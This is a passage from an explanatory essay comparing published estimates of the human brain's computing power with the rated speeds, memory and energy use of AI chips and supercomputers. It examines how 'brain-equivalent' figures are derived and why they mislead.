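The estimated computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share one network. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s whether it predicts one cell or a few thousand, because nearly all the computation happens in its early layers. Carlsmith divided that figure among 2,500 cells. Dividing it among the ten or so that a typical experiment records would have made the figure per cell about 200 times higher. The networks may also be inefficient. An image-recognition program that processes ten 224-by-224-pixel colour pictures a second needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network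 needs for a 50-by-50 black-and-white patch. For these reasons Carlsmith treats the high retina figures as only weak evidence that the range estimated by counting spikes is too low.

### Comparing AI programs with parts of the brain

Estimates can also start from image-recognition programs, because some of their units respond to edges and curves much as neurons in the visual cortex do. Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. It takes 10^9 FLOPs per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, which is roughly how fast people can recognise them.

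Getting from there to a whole brain takes two more numbers. One is the share of the brain's capacity that goes into this kind of recognition. The other is how much more computing the program would need to match people outside the test, where they recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. In the middle case, Carlsmith assumed a share of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent and a hundredfold increase:

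10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Carlsmith's low and high cases run from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, almost the same range as counting spikes gives. He called the two assumed numbers "very made-up", and the share is the harder one to defend. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in the first visual area of monkeys' cortex, and the picture on show accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In mice, activity in the same area also reflects how the animal is moving. Carlsmith compares estimating the share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and there may not be even a roughly right answer.

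Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Baidu's speech recogniser needed about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler assumed that a person uses at least a thousandth of the brain for the same task, which puts the whole brain at no more than 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system, at one sentence a second, gave 10^13 on the assumption that the task takes 1 per cent of the brain. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity", an upper limit well above the figures from his examples. A similar comparison in Kurzweil's 2005 book, based on software that locates sounds, gives 10^14.

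The result can depend heavily on the task chosen. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in your head takes minutes and uses much of the brain, but a computer does it in one FLOP. A comparison based on that task would put the whole brain at about one FLOP/s or less. Recognising objects is a fairer test because brains evolved to do it. But all these comparisons use tasks that AI systems could already do when the estimates were made, so they leave out the brain's other abilities, which may need more computing.

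### What twenty watts allows

Physics sets a limit that doesn't depend on how neurons work. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, gives the smallest amount of energy that it takes to erase one bit of information. A bit is either 0 or 1. To erase it, a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before, and afterwards nothing in the machine records which it was. The machine now has fewer possible states, so it has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the machine has to pass at least a matching amount of disorder to its surroundings, as heat. The minimum is:

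energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, appears because erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit, the same figure as in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020). A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives 1.6 × 10^22 because it uses a minimum of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the standard value. Both figures are close to 10^22.

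This is only an upper limit, because real devices use far more energy than the minimum. Nvidia's V100 chip draws 300 watts, which at room temperature would be enough to erase about 10^23 bits per second. The chip does 10^14 FLOP/s, so each FLOP uses about a billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Neurons aren't close to the minimum either. According to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, a single spike uses enough energy to erase nearly eight billion bits.

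Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, based his estimate on the energy that nerve impulses actually use. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. Merkle calculated that each jump takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. If 10 of the brain's watts go into useful signalling, impulses can make at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second in total. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he needed the average distance between synapses, which the textbooks did not give. He reasoned that a person recognises an image in about a tenth of a second, during which a signal can travel about 100 millimetres and cross at most 100 synapses. He therefore assumed one synapse per millimetre. This assumption is the weak step, because it treats one signal's route as typical of the whole brain. His result is more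 than a million times lower than the Landauer ceiling.

The Landauer ceiling limits how many bits can be erased per second, so converting it to FLOP/s requires an estimate of how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits. At 8 bits per FLOP, 20 watts allows about 10^21 FLOP/s, but existing designs for multiplying circuits would allow only about 10^19. A computer that keeps enough information to run each step backwards doesn't have to erase anything, and in theory any computation can work this way. If the brain computed like that, matching it with ordinary arithmetic could take more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

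Carlsmith considers this unlikely, which is the main reason he gives a probability of under 10 per cent to needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Several of the physicists and computer scientists he consulted also doubted it. The brain has to discard information constantly, for instance when it reduces the light from an approaching rock to a decision to duck. Its parts are also large, warm and noisy, while engineers find reversible computers extremely hard to build even under controlled conditions. The brain's fuel use also suggests a limit below 10^21. It breaks down at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP, the cell's main fuel, each second. If each molecule powered the equivalent of one FLOP, matching the brain would take no more than 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very confident that each FLOP takes at least ten molecules, which would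 lower the limit to 2 × 10^19.

Carlsmith found these arguments about hardware more persuasive than the appeal to Landauer's principle, though he accepts that they are not a proof. Not all the experts he consulted agreed. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought some processes in the brain might come close to reversibility.

The ceiling is most useful for judging very high figures. Scaled up to a whole brain, Beniaguev and colleagues' network for imitating a single neuron would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With 8-bit numbers, that arithmetic would erase at least 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second, more than twice what 20 watts allows even on perfect conventional hardware. The brain runs on 20 watts, so real neurons probably do something that takes less arithmetic than the network uses to predict them. Sandberg similarly checked the Hodgkin–Huxley model and found that simulating every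 synapse as a separate compartment would take about a seventeenth of the operations his ceiling allows. The simulation would reach the ceiling if each operation erased a few digits, so a computer could run it on the brain's power only if its hardware were almost perfect.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Large computers spend much of their time and energy moving data from one part to another, and the brain uses a substantial share of its energy to send spikes along axons. AI Impacts therefore estimated how fast the brain passes messages, using a test designed for supercomputers. In the test, a machine searches a huge random network of points and has to follow every link, or edge. The score is the number of traversed edges per second, or TEPS. For the brain, AI Impacts treated neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge:

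(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

In 2014 the best supercomputer on this test, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10^13, near the bottom of the brain's range. The test is a reasonable way to compare communication, although each point in its networks has about 32 links and a neuron has thousands.

The weak step in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* is the conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s. Among eight supercomputers, the typical machine had about 500 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated how similar the brain's ratio is likely to be. In computers, the ratio depends on design choices and has changed over time.

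Christiano used a similar argument to get a lower figure. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 moves 10 times as much data within the chip and 300 times as much in and out of it. If the chip communicates more than the brain, it may also compute at least as much, which would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith, who had not vetted these figures, pointed out that comparing memory gives a different answer. At about one byte per synapse, the brain has the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Estimates based on the same chip can therefore differ more than a thousandfold, depending on whether they compare its communication or its memory with the brain's.

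### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates from every method, including those that count signals.

| Method | FLOP/s for a whole brain | Weak step |
|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 | How much arithmetic a spike needs |
| Counting spikes at the maximum firing rate (Ma and Guo) | 9 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 | No brain fires that fast |
| Storage capacity (Ma and Guo) | 6 × 10^18 | Assumes the brain uses its whole memory 20 times a second |
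| Network that imitates one neuron (Beniaguev and colleagues) | 2 × 10^21 | A smaller network may do |
| Retina, edges and motion (Moravec) | 10^14; 10^12 to 10^15 with other scalings | Scaling up from the retina |
| Retina, deep networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | Scaling, and wasteful networks |
| Visual cortex, image recognition (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Share of the brain that does the task |
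| Speech and translation (Drexler) | below 10^15 | Share of the brain that does the task |
| Energy of nerve impulses (Merkle) | 2 × 10^15 synapse operations | Distance between synapses |
| Landauer's principle | ceiling of about 10^21 | Assumes the brain erases bits as computers do |
| Communication (AI Impacts) | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | Ratio taken from supercomputers |
| Communication (Christiano) | 10^14 or less | Ratio taken from one chip |

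AI Impacts collected published estimates of the brain's computing power from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. It had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015, and it warned that some of the figures didn't look credible even at first glance. Many of the highest figures, such as Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^25 for cell chemistry, are for emulating the brain's machinery rather than doing its tasks. Estimates for the tasks mostly fall between 10^12 and 10^17.

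### Why a dozen estimates are not a dozen pieces of evidence

Many of the figures in the table overlap between 10^13 and 10^17, but some of this overlap was inevitable because many of them share inputs, so it is limited evidence of their accuracy. For example, the communication estimate from AI Impacts multiplies synapses by spikes per second and then by about 500 FLOPs, which is the spike-counting formula with a larger last factor. AI Impacts called its TEPS measure "relatively independent" of estimates based on computation, which is fair as long as the result stays in TEPS. Converting it to FLOP/s adds only a fact about supercomputers. If neurons turned out to fire ten times as often as researchers think, the spike-counting estimates and the communication estimate would both rise tenfold and agree as closely as they do now.

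The two early estimates from the retina overlap in the same way. Merkle reported that his estimate of 10^12 to 10^14 agreed well with Moravec's. Both started from a million nerve fibres and about 100 operations per detection, and Merkle cited Moravec's book.

Even the estimates within Carlsmith's range partly depend on one another. He gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s separately for synapses, for working out whether neurons fire and, at the upper end, for learning, but explains that he didn't analyse the three independently. He started with one FLOP per spike and noticed that allowing 10 to 100 times more would cover most of the other models he had come across.

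Later work often borrows a figure instead of making a new estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* openly defers to Carlsmith. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also starts from his 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. It then raises this by one to two orders of magnitude, to 10^24 FLOP a year or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. Neither paper adds evidence about the brain to Carlsmith's, though readers who see both figures might count them as two estimates. The 10^16 in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* comes from reviews that count synaptic events, so it also belongs with the spike counts.

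The energy ceiling and the comparisons with AI programs are the estimates that depend least on the spike counts. The ceiling rules out only figures above about 10^21, and even that isn't certain. The comparisons could in principle show that the spike counts are badly wrong, but they range from 10^12 to 10^20 and depend on guesses about how much of the brain does a given task. Carlsmith takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that his range is not much too low, and they can't support much more than that.

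## The computer's side of the ratio, and what the division does

Engineers know exactly how their chips work, but the computer's figure still depends on which rating is used. A maker's own ratings for a single chip can differ more than a thousandfold, and the maker usually advertises the highest.

### One chip, seven ratings

Nvidia's current chip for AI data centres is the Rubin GPU. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations at the same time. It stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits. More bits make a number more precise, but calculating with it then takes more circuitry and energy, so the chip does fewer calculations per second. The table lists Nvidia's ratings for one Rubin chip and divides each by Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, to give a number of brains.

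| Numbers used | Rated speed | Brains at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 50 petaFLOPS | 50 |
| 4-bit, dense | 35 petaFLOPS | 35 |
| 8-bit | 17.5 petaFLOPS | 17.5 |
| 16-bit | 4 petaFLOPS | 4 |
| 32-bit, rounded before multiplying | 2 petaFLOPS | 2 |
| 32-bit | 130 teraFLOPS | 0.13 |
| 64-bit | 33 teraFLOPS | 0.033 |

The top rating is about 1,500 times the bottom one. A dense rating assumes the chip does every calculation, while a sparse rating assumes many of the numbers are zeros, which it can skip. Nvidia promotes the sparse 4-bit rating, which Tom's Hardware calls the chip's "headline performance figure".

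The right rating depends on the work. AI models tolerate low precision, but many scientific simulations need 64 bits, so the supercomputer ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips at 2 zettaFLOPS, about 1,100 times the speed of El Capitan. The same chips' 64-bit ratings add up to 1.3 exaFLOPS, about three-quarters of El Capitan's speed. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet also lists a second 64-bit figure of 200 teraFLOPS per chip, six times the rating in the table. That figure is for multiplying grids of numbers with a method that imitates 64-bit arithmetic on the chip's low-precision circuits.

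The choice of precision also changes how fast chips seem to be improving. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller lists the ratings of the H100, an older Nvidia chip that has no 4-bit mode. Its highest rating is 4 petaFLOPS, at 8 bits, so by highest ratings Nvidia went from 4 brains per chip with the H100 to 50 with Rubin. At 64 bits, however, the H100's 60 teraFLOPS is nearly twice Rubin's speed. Shiller also gives the H100 2 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, double the 989 teraFLOPS that Suleyman quotes, because Shiller's figure is sparse and Suleyman's is dense.

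The 8-bit rating is the most suitable for comparison with the brain, because Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough to model a neuron. By that rating, a Rubin chip has the computing power of 17.5 brains, about a third of the number from the headline figure.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

The ratings are also peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if data arrives as fast as it can use it. El Capitan achieved its 1.809 exaFLOPS on a test problem, so that figure isn't directly comparable with a chip's rating. Sachin Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes that AI hardware in 2026 does about 10^12 FLOP per joule in real work, after losses to cooling, idle time and moving data. Rubin's top rating works out at 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, 25 times as much. A Rubin chip draws about 2 kilowatts, so at Sharma's rate it would do about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or two brains' worth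 instead of fifty.

Memory is a large part of the problem. According to Nvidia's current specifications, a Rubin chip can read 19.2 terabytes a second from its memory. An 8-bit number takes up one byte, so the chip can fetch about 19 trillion numbers a second, but it can do 17.5 quadrillion calculations in that time. To run at full speed, it has to use each number about 900 times. Training can come close, because many examples pass through the same parameters together. Memory speed limits other work. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an analysis of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, gives the example of a model that has to keep rereading a large stored record of the conversation while it writes an answer.

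This gap is widening. Nvidia claims up to five times the FLOP/s of its previous generation, but memory speed rose only 2.7 times by the figure in that analysis. The June datasheet listed memory speed as 22 terabytes a second, but Nvidia has since lowered that to 19.2, which makes the increase about 2.4 times.

Memory would be an even tighter limit for a program that copied the brain synapse by synapse. Each synapse has its own strength, and a spike reaches it about once a second or less, so the program couldn't reuse the strengths it fetched. Storing 10^14 to 10^15 of them at one byte each would fill the memory of about 350 to 3,500 Rubin chips. One Rubin chip could therefore hold at most about one 350th of a brain's synapses, even though it counts as 17.5 brains in arithmetic.

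Chip makers rate a cluster by adding up the rated speeds of its chips. A Rubin chip has 50 petaFLOPS and a rack of 72 has 3.6 exaFLOPS. The 40-rack system described in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* has 60 exaFLOPS. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, these equal 50, 3,600 and 60,000 brains, and the 100-megawatt data centre equals 2 million. In an article, the phrase "Nvidia's new AI computer" alone could refer to any of them.

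The sum leaves out the time that chips spend exchanging data. A Rubin chip reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, but exchanges data with the rest of its rack at 3 terabytes a second and with machines outside the rack at 0.45. Zanichelli and colleagues count these links among the main limits on brain simulation. They also report that researchers have run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large GPU clusters.

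A GPU also reaches its rated speed only on work that applies the same operation to many numbers at once. Shiller considers it hard to say how much less useful this restriction makes a FLOP. The brain works in parallel too, but in a much less regimented way, so its activity may not suit a GPU well.

### Dividing by the brain estimate

Suppose that someone has settled on a figure for the computer, 10^18 FLOP/s, and now divides it by a brain estimate.

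| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Where a figure of that size comes from | Brains in a 10^18 FLOP/s machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 100,000 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's best guess | 1,000 |
| 10^18 | Emulating every neuron and spike | 1 |
| 10^22 | Above the energy ceiling for ordinary hardware | 0.0001 |

The answers for the same machine differ by a factor of a billion, and any error in the brain estimate multiplies with any error on the computer's side. One Rubin chip can come out as 5,000 brains (the sparse 4-bit rating divided by 10^13) or 1/3,000 of a brain (the 64-bit rating divided by 10^17). Neither pairing is sensible, but both use published figures, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell which figures were used.

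Uncertainty about the brain's computing power does not affect a comparison between two machines, because the brain estimate cancels out. If one data centre is rated at 2 million brains and another at 1 million, using the same estimate, the first has twice the computing power. Comparing them in FLOP/s gives the same ratio.

Averaging over the uncertainty does not settle how many brains a machine equals, because the result depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose that the brain estimate is equally likely to be 10^14, 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP/s, and that the machine runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. The machine then equals ten brains, one brain or a tenth of a brain, and the average is 3.7. But the average of the three brain estimates is 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the machine has only 27 per cent of that. Both calculations are correct, but the lowest brain estimate has the most influence on the first and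 the highest has the most influence on the second.

A more realistic version uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve. With a median of 10^15 and a spread (standard deviation) of one order of magnitude, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 10^14 and 10^16, and about 95 per cent lies within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. The average of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, by a factor that depends only on the spread, *s*, in orders of magnitude:

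average ÷ median = e^((s × ln 10)² ÷ 2)

For a spread of one order of magnitude, the factor is about 14. The number of brains in a given machine also has a lognormal distribution with the same spread, so the factor applies there too, and a machine of 10^15 FLOP/s averages about 14 brains. But the average brain estimate is 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the machine has only 0.07 of that. With a spread of two orders of magnitude, the same machine averages about 40,000 brains but has only one 40,000th of the average brain estimate. Averaging the number of brains therefore gives a higher figure the more uncertain the brain estimate is.

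The median is more consistent, because it gives one brain whichever way the division is done, but it hides the spread. The distribution also gives the chance that the machine's speed exceeds the brain estimate, which is 50 per cent at 10^15 FLOP/s and about 98 per cent at 10^17. Those odds are only as reliable as the curve, which probably understates the chance of extreme values. It gives about a one-in-a-billion chance that the brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s, whereas Carlsmith said only that the chance was under 10 per cent.

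### The brain as a unit

Shiller's brain unit, 10^15 FLOP/s, is a tenth of Sharma's, and the two also measure the computer's side differently. Shiller adds up the peak ratings of the AI chips made in 2025 and gets about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 13 million brains. Sharma starts from the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2024, guesses that AI accounted for 5 to 30 per cent of the computing, and applies the working rate of 10^12 FLOP per joule. That gives 180,000 to 1.1 million brains. The two totals cover different years and different sets of chips, but much of the gap comes from the different brain estimates and from Shiller's use of peak speeds where Sharma uses working speeds.

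Shiller estimates how many human-like AI systems the world could run, using several units. One is a "cognitive brain" of 10^14 FLOP/s, which leaves out the parts of the brain that mainly run the body. Another is a small language model, Llama-2 7B, at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. In his moderate scenario for 2030, the same 0.01 per cent of the world's AI computing power could run about 62,000 whole brains, 620,000 cognitive brains or 44 million copies of the small model. Shiller thinks AI models are a more sensible guide than biology, because future systems probably won't work like brains.

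Sharma calls the brain-equivalent a "deliberately rough yardstick" and asks readers to treat particular counts as good to within a factor of ten, which is a reasonable use of a convention. Horsepower is also a convention, and it works even though few horses match it, because everyone who uses it means the same number of watts. Nobody has fixed a value for the brain-equivalent in that way, so for now a figure in brains needs its conversion rate beside it. A reader who has that rate can work out the FLOP/s and use that instead.

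The division is also easy to get wrong when the numbers are this long. In one example, Shiller divides 2 × 10^22 by 10^18 and gives the result both as 2 × 10^4, which is correct, and as "two thousand", which is not.

### Work and speed

A brain estimate is a speed, in FLOP/s, but the figure for training an AI model is an amount of work, in FLOP. Dividing 10^26 FLOP by 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, which is how long one brain would take to do the same amount of computing. Readers may mistake the 10^11 for a hundred billion brains. Carlsmith's range also makes a large difference here, since the same training run would take one brain about 32 years at 10^17 FLOP/s and about 320,000 years at 10^13 FLOP/s.

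Converting the run into a number of brains requires knowing how long it lasted. If it took 90 days, the computers averaged 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 13,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. If it took 30 days, they averaged the equivalent of about 39,000 brains. A headline that gives a number of brains for a training run therefore either relies on an assumed duration or confuses FLOP with FLOP/s.

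If the spelling leaves the unit unclear, it helps to ask what the figure describes. A finished job, such as a training run, has a total number of operations, while a machine, such as a chip, has a speed in operations per second.

### Parameters and synapses

People also compare AI with the brain by size. A model's parameters play a role somewhat like that of synapse strengths. Nvidia's projections for Rubin include training a model with 10 trillion parameters. That is 1 to 10 per cent of the number of synapses in the brain, which is between 10^14 and 10^15.

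Comparing parameters with synapses is a comparison of memory, since both store adjustable values. It does not measure speed, because models use their parameters far more often than brains use their synapses. Shiller uses the rule of thumb that a language model does two FLOP per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it processes. Meta's Llama-3 405B has 405 billion parameters, so at 100 tokens a second it does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. (Shiller's table has 8 × 10^14, ten times what the rule gives.) That is 8 per cent of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, while the model has only 0.04 to 0.4 per cent as many parameters as the brain has synapses, so it looks 20 to 200 times closer to a brain by speed than by size.

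Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use for each token. Nvidia's 10-trillion-parameter example is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. A fair comparison would match storage with storage, in bytes, and keep that separate from any claim about how much thinking gets done.

### Watts and watts

The brain's 20 watts often appear beside the power of AI hardware, as in the Business Today article from February. Nvidia's 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 5 million brains. But a data centre can serve a huge number of people at once, while a brain serves one. The comparison also counts the data centre's cooling but not the body that keeps the brain alive, which brings a person's total to about 100 watts.

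Sharma makes a more careful comparison, of computing per joule, and concludes that a cortex on 20 watts outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware at the same kind of pattern recognition. This conclusion comes from dividing an estimate of the brain's computing speed by 20 watts, not from a test. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, 50 times Sharma's working rate for AI hardware. At 10^17 FLOP/s it is 5,000 times as efficient as the hardware, and at 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, it is only half as efficient. So even the claim that the brain uses less energy for its computing depends on the brain estimate.

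A fair comparison would leave out FLOP and measure how many joules a person and a machine each use to do the same task equally well.

### Training a model and raising a child

When asked about AI's electricity use at an event in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," and mentioned twenty years of life and food (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*.

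Altman gave no figures, but at 2,000 kilocalories a day, twenty years of food comes to about 17 megawatt-hours. Sharma estimates that a leading training run in 2026 takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would use 83 gigawatt-hours at the energy efficiency he assumes. That is enough to feed nearly 5,000 people from birth to the age of twenty.

On these figures, training a model takes far more energy than raising a child, but a company can copy the trained model and use it for millions of people. A fair comparison should spread the training energy over everything the model goes on to do, and the energy in a child's twenty years of food over a lifetime of work. It should count only part of that food energy as spent on learning, since children also need energy to grow, move and keep warm.

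Altman also counted the energy used in the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. If that energy counts, it belongs on the computer's side of the ratio as well as the brain's, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and the engineers who build them are products of the same evolution.

He also proposed a better comparison, between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy a trained model uses to do the same. He thought AI had "probably" caught up on that measure. In June 2025 he had put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) compares that figure with Google's 0.24 for a median text prompt to its Gemini model and Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 0.3 for a typical query to GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

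A brain running on 20 watts uses 0.34 watt-hours in about a minute, and a whole person running on 100 watts uses that much in about 12 seconds. Altman's claim is therefore plausible for a question that takes a person several minutes to answer, but wrong for one they can answer at once. The 0.34 figure predates GPT-5, and Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that energy use varies with the complexity of the request. The comparison is fair only if the person and the model give equally good answers.

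## Whether equal computing power means equal ability

A chip can match an estimate of the brain's computing power and still be unable to do anything a brain does. Whether it can depends on its software and on how "equal" is defined.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

According to Carlsmith, people who call a machine equivalent to a brain could mean any of four things. One is that it has just enough computing power to do the brain's tasks, by any method. A task here is a relationship between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and writing a program that solves it within an hour. This meaning doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. Moravec may have meant this kind of equivalence when he asked how soon machines would be "powerful enough to approximate the human intellect".

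The brain shows how much computing power is enough for a task, but not the minimum needed, just as the existing bridge in Carlsmith's comparison doesn't show the fewest bricks needed. Christiano expected the brain to be close to the minimum for at least some tasks, those where its methods are nearly as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith didn't investigate this, but if Christiano is right, estimates of the brain's computing power are a better guide to the minimum than the bridge is to the fewest bricks.

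A stricter definition also requires the machine to do the tasks the way a brain does. The computing power needed then depends on how closely the machine must resemble a brain, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulation range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s. If the standard is loose enough, any method meets it and the extra requirement has no effect.

Someone who wants to build the machine might care more about which systems engineers could find, by training or by design. A very efficient program that does everything a brain does might exist without anyone ever discovering it. An estimate of the computing power such systems need depends on how good people are at searching, so it changes over the years even though the brain stays the same.

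The remaining meaning treats the brain as an ordinary computer with a speed rating. Carlsmith thinks this either means doing the brain's tasks, whether or not by the brain's methods, or raises further questions.

His 10^15 FLOP/s is an amount of computing power that he thinks is probably enough for any one task a human brain can do. It isn't an equivalence in any of these senses, and it doesn't have to be enough for a "superbrain" that performs every task at the level of the best human.

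### Software, training and data

The computing power a task needs depends on the program, and a better program can make up for a slower machine. Carlsmith illustrates this with curves from AI Impacts, each joining the combinations of hardware and software that perform equally well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, playing at about a world champion's level over those ten games. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

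Deep Blue had less computing power than most estimates give the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, rated it at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought the match supported his brain estimate, because Kasparov might well be able to apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as unnatural as chess. But nobody knew what share Kasparov used, so almost any ratio would have fitted the result. By the same reasoning, the phone's win would put the share of brainpower used for chess thousands of times lower.

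Image recognition is similar. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs about as accurately as a person, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to work at human speed, which is a hundred-thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. These programs show that a machine can outperform people at a task with far less computing power than a brain has. They don't prove that the brain estimates are too high, because each program does only one task and the estimates cover everything a brain can do.

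Modern AI programs get their abilities from training, which takes far more computation than using the result. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image recogniser that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Suppose a system with a brain's abilities took a billion times as much computation to train as to run for one second. A computer just fast enough to run it in real time would then need a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to train it.

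AI systems also need much more training data than people do. Meta trained Llama-3 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading three or four words a second, without sleeping, would read three or four billion words in 32 years, so the model's training text was about 3,000 times as long. FLOP/s figures don't measure how much a brain or a model learns from each example, or how much memory it has. A Rubin chip has far too little memory to store a brain's synapses.

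### Supercomputers that passed the brain estimates

If computing power alone were enough for human-level ability, computers should have gained that ability when they matched the brain's FLOP/s. The table lists the year a supercomputer first exceeded each brain estimate on the 64-bit test used for the world ranking.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Where it comes from | First supercomputer above it | Year |
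|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec in the 1980s; bottom of Carlsmith's range | Earth Simulator, Japan | 2002 |
| 10^14 | Moravec in 1998 | Blue Gene/L, United States | 2005 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's best guess | Roadrunner, United States | 2008 |
| 2 × 10^16 | Kurzweil's figure in the Edge talk | Tianhe-2, China | 2013 |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | Summit, United States | 2018 |

None of these machines acquired human abilities. When Carlsmith published his report in 2020, Japan's Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, four times the top of his range, but no computer could do the range of work a person can. According to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the research group AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would reach the human level in 2010. The computing power he thought it needed arrived eight years early, but AI had not reached the human level by 2010.

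This doesn't refute Carlsmith, who said that his figures gave no reason to expect AI as capable as the brain any time soon. The test is also imperfect, because the owners of these supercomputers used them for work such as climate and nuclear weapons simulations, and nobody tried to train a mind on one. But the record counts against the idea that ability follows from hardware alone, which readers must assume if they conclude that a computer with the brain's computing power can do what a brain does.

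AI training runs have also passed one estimate of the computation a brain does in 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that is about 10^24 FLOP. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2022, according to Epoch AI, but it could not do most of what a 32-year-old can. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the total is 10^26 FLOP, which the largest training runs passed only in 2025. By early 2026 the best AI systems were completing software tasks that take people hours. Someone using the high estimate would have roughly predicted when AI became good at a wide range of work, which is partly why many researchers still take such comparisons seriously.

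### The case that computing power sets the pace

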